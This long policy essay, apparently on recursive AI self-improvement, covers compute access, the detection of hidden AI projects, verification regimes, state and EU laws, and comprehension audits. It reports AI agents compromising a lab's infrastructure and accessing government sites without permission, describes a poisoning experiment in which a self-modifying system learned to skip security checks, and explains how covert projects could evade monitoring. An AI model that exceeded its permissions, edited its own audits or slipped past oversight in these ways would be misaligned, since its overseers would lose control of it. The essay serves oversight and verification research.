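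A large company can also avoid the fixed-hardware problem in a way that a small or secret project cannot. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which help train better models. A project without customers has to use the chips it has or find another source of money.

### Renting

Developers don't need to own chips to pursue self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Self-improvement startups rent chips too. In July 2026 Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million deal to run its automated research on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon (2026). Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the company's advantage would compound as its "research loops run autonomously".

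Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour. At that price, the money would pay for about 19,000 chips for one year or 6,000 for three. This is only a rough estimate, because Recursive may get a discount or use other kinds of chip. Even 19,000 chips would be about 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Recursive is betting that this is enough for its method. In its first public results, its system set records on three benchmarks, beating one mark that people had spent two years improving. Critics can no longer say the company has shown nothing, but two of the benchmarks reward training small language models quickly, so it's still unclear how well the method works at the frontier. Amazon also promises to let Recursive run many experiments in parallel, which would turn months of work into days. But running a hundred experiments at once is less useful than running them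 one after another, because nobody can use the result of one to design the next.

The provider could also cut off a serious attempt at RSI, which would be one of its larger accounts. A small project is harder to notice but has less computing power.

Governments can restrict renting too. In April 2026, American rules still generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips in other countries. How much they rent is almost entirely unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed new models because it cannot get enough advanced chips. Restrictions on renting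 therefore seem to affect at least the large companies that need a lot of compute.

### Getting a model without training one

Even a well-equipped project would waste most of its money if it had to train its first AI model that can do research from scratch. The easiest alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run without permission. The developer cannot switch off or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

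Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure:

- On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- On hacking ability, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.
- On tests whose questions are public, *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months. On private tests, which developers can't train for, the gap was eight to ten months.
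- On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

The private tests are probably the better guide for someone who wants an AI to do research, since research problems do not come with published answers. A lag of a few months also matters more than it used to. If efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, and open-weight models trail by the same time on this skill as on others, a four-month lag means wasting about 2.5 times as much compute as the leaders, and a nine-month lag means wasting eight times as much.

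The gap may be widening. Some Chinese developers are thought to have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, though several deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that American labs have strengthened their defences against distillation and hide more of their models' reasoning, and that the lag could grow to nine months. Distillation can bring a weaker model closer to the stronger one, but by then the stronger model's developer has usually moved on to a better model. To overtake the leading labs, a developer still has to do original research, which needs compute.

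Another option is to pay for a closed model and use it as the researcher, as Vincent Conitzer did in his small trial. This gives access to the best models on sale, but the seller sets the terms, and most labs forbid customers to use their models to build competitors. The seller can also make the model refuse to help. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how much its model would help with frontier AI research, but later reversed the decision. Such limits are hard to draw because a student, a biology lab and a reckless startup may all ask for help with the same training code. A limit would also protect Anthropic from competitors, so customers would have reason to doubt that it was only about safety.

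Models still refuse some AI research. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell what prompted the refusals. Refusals might slow down someone who relies on a single closed model, but not someone who can switch to an open-weight one.

### Scattered and smuggled chips

People without a data centre might pool chips from many places. More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier labs. But chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024, an early demonstration called INTELLECT-1 used machines on three continents to train a model with ten billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

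Experiments are easier to spread across many locations than a single large training run, because each can run independently on a few machines. A dispersed group could therefore do a good deal of research but would struggle to use its discoveries to train a strong new model, and recursive self-improvement needs both. The group would also need many chip owners to take part, or someone would have to take over their machines without permission.

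Smuggling has moved far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using. But those chips went to many buyers over several years. One organisation would find it much harder to get that many, and would then need buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

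Smuggling is mainly an option for countries, or for companies whose governments tolerate it. An individual who could afford tens of thousands of smuggled chips could more easily rent chips.

### Theft and insiders

Stealing a frontier model would remove the lag, and the thief could turn off the model's refusals. But if open-weight models are four months behind, anyone could download an equally good model after about four months, unless the thief had improved the stolen one. Stealing a model the lab had not yet released would give a longer head start.

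Someone who stole a model would also need chips to run it. A single running copy is of little use for research on the scale of a frontier lab, where tens of thousands of agents work at once. A government with its own data centres could make good use of a stolen model, but a small group would soon run short of compute. The group might do better to steal the lab's research findings, which could save months of experiments and need no hardware to use.

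Nobody outside the labs knows how likely a theft is. OpenAI found in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so a frontier lab's internal defences can fail. Anthropic now says it has crossed the threshold by which it had planned to have much stronger security, so it is urgent to know how strong its security is.

Insiders already have the newest models, the training code and the chips in one place, so they don't need to move anything. Even a small share of the compute is a lot. One per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is about 12,000 H100-equivalents, in the same range as what Recursive's $410 million might rent.

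A junior engineer could hardly take that much hardware unnoticed, but a senior researcher with a large allocation could start the work openly. They could describe it as an ordinary project on automated research, a description that might be true at a company already automating its research.

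## How a hidden project could be found

If a senior researcher turns part of a lab's computers over to an unsupervised project, only colleagues are likely to notice, because the data centre looks the same from above and uses about as much electricity as before. A government or company that builds a secret site may manage to keep its staff quiet, but it has to buy chips, put up a building and find a power supply, which outsiders could notice.

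In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that cheating on a pause in AI development would be much harder to detect than cheating on older arms-control agreements. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Favaro and Clark wrote. The inputs to a training run also have ordinary uses. A developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

The comparison is only partly right. The largest AI data centres are easier to see than a silo because they use as much power as a small city. But a silo has only one purpose, while nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Observers can therefore find large sites fairly reliably, but they struggle to find small ones and to tell when the owner of a large one is misdescribing the work.

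### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, while more than 80% of data-centre electricity at the time went to other kinds of computing. Chipmakers and distributors hold sales records that governments can demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of these records, since even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable seller.

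Sales records show who bought the chips but not always where they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. A million chips is more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, though the missing ones are probably spread among many owners.

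Future chips could report their location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before the method would work. It would also not cover older chips or the gaming hardware that most proposals leave out.

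### Buildings, heat and electricity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a small research group finds data centres from public information. News reports or cheap satellite images lead the researchers to a site. Sharper images then show the cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and from that they work out the power use and the likely number of chips. They check their estimates against permits for diesel generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates of each building's power fell between 139 and 190 megawatts.

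On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch focuses on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States. But some of Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Even when its researchers understand a building well, they sometimes can't tell who is using it.

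Size matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what a facility needs at three scales, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Chips | Power | Cooling outside | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Few buildings this small have cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind |
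| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined owner could hide a site of 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

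Electricity companies can see when a customer's demand hardly changes between day and night, which is typical of a data centre. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern, and a site using 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation or a spy to see the records, and a site with its own generator might not appear in them.

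A project can also be split among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. If training across distant sites keeps improving, 20 such clusters could do the work of one site with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government breaking a treaty would be willing to pay 30% more to train this way.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could train a model on 100,000 chips under the sea, but only with help from the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and from ships that lay power cables, whose movements others can track. The best time to find such a site is during construction. A disused mine is easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention.

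Satellites will also miss increasingly capable projects over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these trends would cut the electricity needed almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 100 megawatts now would need about 4 megawatts in two years, well under the 10-megawatt limit. It would then be reproducing an old result, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous even if better ones existed.

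### Customers, money, hiring and traffic

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. It usually does not know what the customer is computing. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 H100s would cost about $219 million a year, which would make the renter a major customer. Renting 100 would cost about $2 million, which is unremarkable. A larger customer could also divide its work among several providers. Several proposals for AI agreements would require providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. This would help identify foreign buyers and shell companies, but it would not help with a well-known AI company.

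Spending on construction could also reveal a project. Epoch AI estimates a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total capacity, or roughly $300 million for a 10-megawatt site. Banks, investors, tax officials and auditors might notice sums of that size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat financial audits as a supplement because people can forge documents. They suggest also checking whether reported spending is plausible, for example when a major AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But a state can hide a project in a military budget, and an employee using a lab's computers need not spend anything.

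*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining scattered records until a pattern appears, as money laundering investigators do. It describes people in Ukraine who built a tool for searching government purchasing records to estimate how much computing power the country has. Cryptocurrency payments also leave a public record, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence, quotes a specialist who warns that analysts can read too much into it.

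A secret project can be exposed when its researchers go quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Someone might likewise notice that a group of well-known AI researchers had stopped publishing, but today they might just have joined a startup. This clue is also getting weaker as AI agents take over research. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, but a project that relied on agents might need only a handful of people.

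Network operators and intelligence agencies can see how much data moves between sites, even when encryption hides the contents. Training one model across several sites involves sending large amounts of data between them at regular intervals. Separate experiments require very little data to be sent, so the sites could do much of their research without producing this traffic pattern. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the outside connections of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could still answer users' questions but couldn't join a larger training run. Such a limit would hardly affect experiments that fit on 128 chips.

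### People who talk

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check that AI developers are following rules. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The technical methods need more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined government, but investigators could start using the other three almost at once.

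People who work on a project can also reveal its purpose, which satellite images don't show. An engineer knows whether anyone still reads the changes that AI agents make. Hiding a building involves more people who could inform on the project, such as the contractors who fit out a mine. Baker and colleagues expect informants to be less useful against a small group whose leaders have vetted its members and keep them under surveillance. Someone working alone with rented chips has no colleagues who could report them.

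Automation will mean that fewer people know about a hidden project, though the project would still need leaders and people to build and maintain its machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone would have to remove that training before a secret project could use these systems, and that person might reveal the project.

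*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether an AI company could keep such rapid self-improvement secret and lists several obstacles. The company might need customers to help it train strong models, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and a leak would become more likely as more staff knew. The need for customers is least of an obstacle for a company that keeps selling its older models while it works on a much better one.

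### How secret nuclear programmes came to light

Nuclear history supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on informants and intelligence. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Several programmes went undetected for years:

- **Iraq:** Inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared in the 1980s. Only after the 1991 Gulf War did they find a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting.
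- **Iran:** An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while it was under construction.
- **Libya:** Western agencies tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later.
- **Syria:** Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor in 2007, inside a building designed to look ordinary. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that it was very likely a reactor.
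- **North Korea:** In 2010 officials showed visiting American scientists a new hall of centrifuges, at a site that satellites had watched for years.

The North Korean case is most like a hidden project inside a lab, because everyone knew about the site but missed what was happening there. Libya's case is encouraging for chip tracking, because specialised parts exposed the buyer.

Uranium enrichment releases tiny particles that nuclear inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can tell from them how far the uranium has been enriched. AI inspectors can't do this, because a finished computation leaves no such particles. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one to see which could work for AI.

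AI projects also move faster than nuclear programmes. The world found Iraq's nuclear programme years late, but before Iraq had a bomb. An uncontrolled project whose AI improved itself every few months might finish before anyone had organised an inspection.

Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, as evidence that countries can build ways to check on each other. It adds that this took decades, which AI developers don't have. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that countries cannot now verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would install special monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trusted,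 where each could check the other's work without revealing secrets. They assume, pessimistically, that developers can train across many small sites and that algorithms improve fast. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a five-year effort started now would finish.

### Research that looks like any other research

These methods look for hidden machines or forbidden training runs, but an uncontrolled RSI project may need neither. The same agents might edit the same kind of code on the same chips as they did the week before, except that nobody would now approve their changes or be able to stop them. Monitoring electricity use or heat would not detect the missing supervision.

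Chen and colleagues found no method in the research literature for showing that a training loop is not improving itself past a given threshold. They also note that a developer may use agents to answer customers or to help train the next model. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening, because both involve running an existing model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised AI development but leaves for future work how to detect forbidden uses of AI, including AI research that could set off uncontrolled development.

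Compute accounting is a good method for catching big training runs. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check it. They then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Small experiments are a problem for this method because they need little chip time.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm what 90% of them were used for. The remaining 720,000 chip-hours are far too few to train a frontier model. But each attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research skill used at most 40 hours on one H100, so the unexplained time would be enough for 18,000 such attempts. A register accurate enough to rule out a secret frontier model could still leave enough unexplained chip time for a large research programme.

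AI can already improve a model without human involvement at modest scale. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that changed the data and methods for the later stage of training a 30-billion-parameter model, started the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. It worked on its own for several weeks and placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. People had set the objective, which bounded the work, and the developers published what they did. If they had wanted to hide the project, it would have looked like any other team's work on improving a model.

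Inspectors with access to a lab could learn more by comparing the number of changes agents make with the number people review, checking whether agents can alter their own tests, and watching staff stop a running system. Each check requires the company's cooperation, and the review records would look complete even if someone approved 500 changes a day without reading them.

### One real case among a thousand

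Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the world has 1,000 large clusters, one of which is running a covert project, and a test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag about 50 clusters and correctly flag at most one. The figure of 1,000 is realistic, since a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325.

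On average, the test flags 0.9 real cases and about 50 of the 999 innocent clusters (5%). A flagged cluster therefore has a 1.8% chance of being the real case (0.9 / 50.85). A government that sabotaged a data centre on this evidence would hit the wrong one about 98 times in 100.

A second signal of the same quality changes this a great deal if the two are independent, meaning that an innocent cluster that fails one test is no more likely to fail the other. The table shows the results when investigators suspect only clusters that fail every test.

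| Tests | Clusters still under suspicion | Chance that a given one is real | Chance of missing the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 85% | 27% |

Each positive test multiplies the odds that a case is real by 18, because the test flags a real case 18 times as often as an innocent one. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 18 to 999 after one positive test and 324 to 999 after two. But requiring every test to agree also lets a real project escape more often, because a single miss is enough.

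Independent signals are hard to find. A secretive military data centre may look suspicious both from above and in purchasing records, although it is doing nothing forbidden. If the second test flagged half of the innocent clusters that the first had flagged, about 25 clusters would remain under suspicion, each with only a 3% chance of being a hidden project. A tip from an employee is valuable because it depends little on how a building looks, but a rumour about a famous lab may come from the same news reports that made investigators suspicious.

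The example also assumes that a covert project exists. If there were only a 10% chance that one existed anywhere, each suspect would again have about a 3% chance of being the project after two independent tests. A test for uncontrolled RSI would probably also be much less accurate, because ordinary AI research would set it off. If it wrongly flagged half of the innocent clusters, there would be about 500 suspects, each with a 0.2% chance of being the project.

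A weak test would still be useful, because inspectors could visit 51 sites much more easily than 1,000. They could also keep a site on the list until they had explained it, whereas a government considering an attack would need far stronger evidence.

### What companies have to report

Laws can require developers to report some of what investigators would otherwise have to discover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half its top speed would take about four months to reach that threshold, so the law starts to apply at about the cluster size at which satellites become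 useful.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be seriously injured. These incidents include theft of a model, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty is the most relevant to RSI, because the most worrying models may never be sold. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and startups below the revenue threshold don't have to send them.

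The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that every hour on computing for research and internal use.

The law also forbids companies to punish "covered employees" who report serious dangers, and requires an anonymous channel for such reports. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had legitimate reasons for its actions. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A technician who noticed strange activity on the chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

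The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower protections of its own. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require outside safety auditors. Auditors could compare what a company reports with what its agents are doing, if they can see the agents' records.

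Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. They must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, and EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company might be able to avoid these duties by keeping a model for internal use.

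The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2026 the news site Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A project that didn't plan to release anything could ignore that rule.

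The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to expose a hidden project at a known company, because it would place government evaluators on site. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once.

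## How to judge what an organisation intends

A government evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic could easily confirm that the company is automating its research, because both companies publish figures on it. The evaluator would find it harder to learn whether the people in charge intend to keep control of the AI, and whether they would still intend to once that required large sacrifices.

### Words and costly acts

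AI companies gain from sounding both bold and careful, because bold plans attract investors and ambitious researchers while careful ones calm regulators, customers and worried staff. Even reckless claims can mislead. For example, Sigil Wen advertised Automaton as needing no human operator, although Conway's servers could probably have stopped most of the agents.

What an organisation says or does is evidence of its intentions only if an organisation with different intentions would be less likely to say or do it. Suppose that 95 in 100 companies that intend to keep control of their AI would promise to do so, and that 90 in 100 other companies would make the same promise. Someone who thinks a company is 50% likely to intend to keep control should move to 51% on hearing the promise. If 40 in 100 of the companies that intend to keep control would hold back a finished model for several weeks,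 but only 10 in 100 of the others would, that delay should move the same person from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but delays probably are better evidence than promises.

OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

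The delay was a disadvantage to OpenAI, but the company had other reasons to accept it. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Paying for outside review is a smaller sacrifice for a company than a delay, unless the reviewers can publish what they find. Giving someone else the power to stop a run may be the largest sacrifice, because the company no longer decides how long the stop lasts. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee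 them. That wording leaves it unclear when anyone outside management has to agree.

### Seven indicators

These indicators are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement, and a single strong case can outweigh it.

1. Published aims cost nothing to write. They are most informative when they are unflattering, since a company that says it wants people out of the loop is probably telling the truth about its wishes, if not about its abilities.
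2. Spending on oversight costs real money, but a company can relabel ordinary testing as safety work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or six days of what it was spending on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026.
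3. Human approval of changes leaves records, but a busy person can approve changes without reading them.
4. Past promises count for more if the company kept them after they became expensive.
5. Staff understanding is hard to fake in front of an expert who asks follow-up questions.
6. Treatment of dissenters shows how much bad news managers want to hear. Jacob Coxon could criticise Anthropic in public as he left, and Mowshowitz took heart from the 1,224 lab employees who signed the July statement on pacing. Whistleblower law protects only some of those who speak up.
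7. The power to stop a run is the strongest indicator if the person who holds it does not answer to the people who want the run, and has already used it.

Approval is weaker evidence than it looks because flaws can pass from one version of a system to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, the system that can rewrite its own procedure for making changes. Researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that led it to tell its agents to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. Someone who reviewed only the later changes could have missed the instruction.

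Pu and colleagues want reviewers to know what changed and why the change was accepted, and to be able to undo it. They also warn that a system able to edit its own audit or rollback procedures can undermine these safeguards. An owner who knowingly gives a system that ability has given up much of their control over it.

### An oral exam for researchers

People can lose control of automated research just by no longer reading it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon said staff had "really no choice" but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's output. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put Anthropic on step 3 of his scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents and people look only at exceptions.

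Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collected these remarks and proposed a remedy in October. A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-made research understand it, and halts the work if they do not. It has several steps:

1. Outside auditors with expert knowledge join the company for months and learn its systems much as new researchers would.
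2. They choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. It may contain the work of hundreds of agents, but whoever directed it and accepted the results answers for all of it.
3. They study the code, results and records without telling the team.
4. They call the team to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. It lasts about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis.
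5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and publish a report inside the company. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

In the meeting, team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

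One critical gap counts as a failure. The company must then pause the work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem. An executive becomes responsible for the fix. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

A modest number of audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this requires:

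| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If staff no longer understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits over three months would almost certainly reveal it. Random audits would usually miss a single project that nobody understands, so auditors would also have to follow clues such as a sudden fall in code review.

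Bodkin and colleagues looked for that clue in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By mid-2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on code with visible AI involvement, and 46% as many on other code. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. Longer code could explain part of the fall in comments, and open-source projects may differ from frontier labs. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers kept approving changes but paid less attention to them.

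The proposal has some weaknesses. Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may be too lenient, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal mandate under which the lab could not choose its auditor. Managers might blame individuals for failures, so the rules forbid using the results in performance reviews. Competition might lead companies to weaken the tests. A secret project inside a lab could avoid them, though Bodkin and colleagues expect controls on large amounts of compute to catch the serious projects.

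Nobody has yet tried the method at a frontier lab. A pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time but only 150 hours from the lab's staff, plus the effort of setting up access. The pilot would not oblige the lab to stop anything, and the lab could hardly object to the workload, so a refusal would be informative. Agreeing to the binding version would be much more informative, because a failed audit could delay a release.

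A failed audit also bears directly on intention, since the executive responsible could no longer plead ignorance if control were later lost.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Comprehension audits require outsiders to have much more access than they used to. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to audits. METR worked under confidentiality agreements, and nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators still often got limited access and information, and little time.

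In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for frontier developers to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their risk reports. On 15 October, about a month after Amodei promised to embed evaluators, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

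Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six independent evaluators as they would to colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. This matters for recursive self-improvement because an automated researcher might invent a new architecture.

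Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the third of Anthropic's three tiers. The first tier covers narrow investigations, and evaluators there need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

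Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, fits this standard poorly because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should hold such a role.

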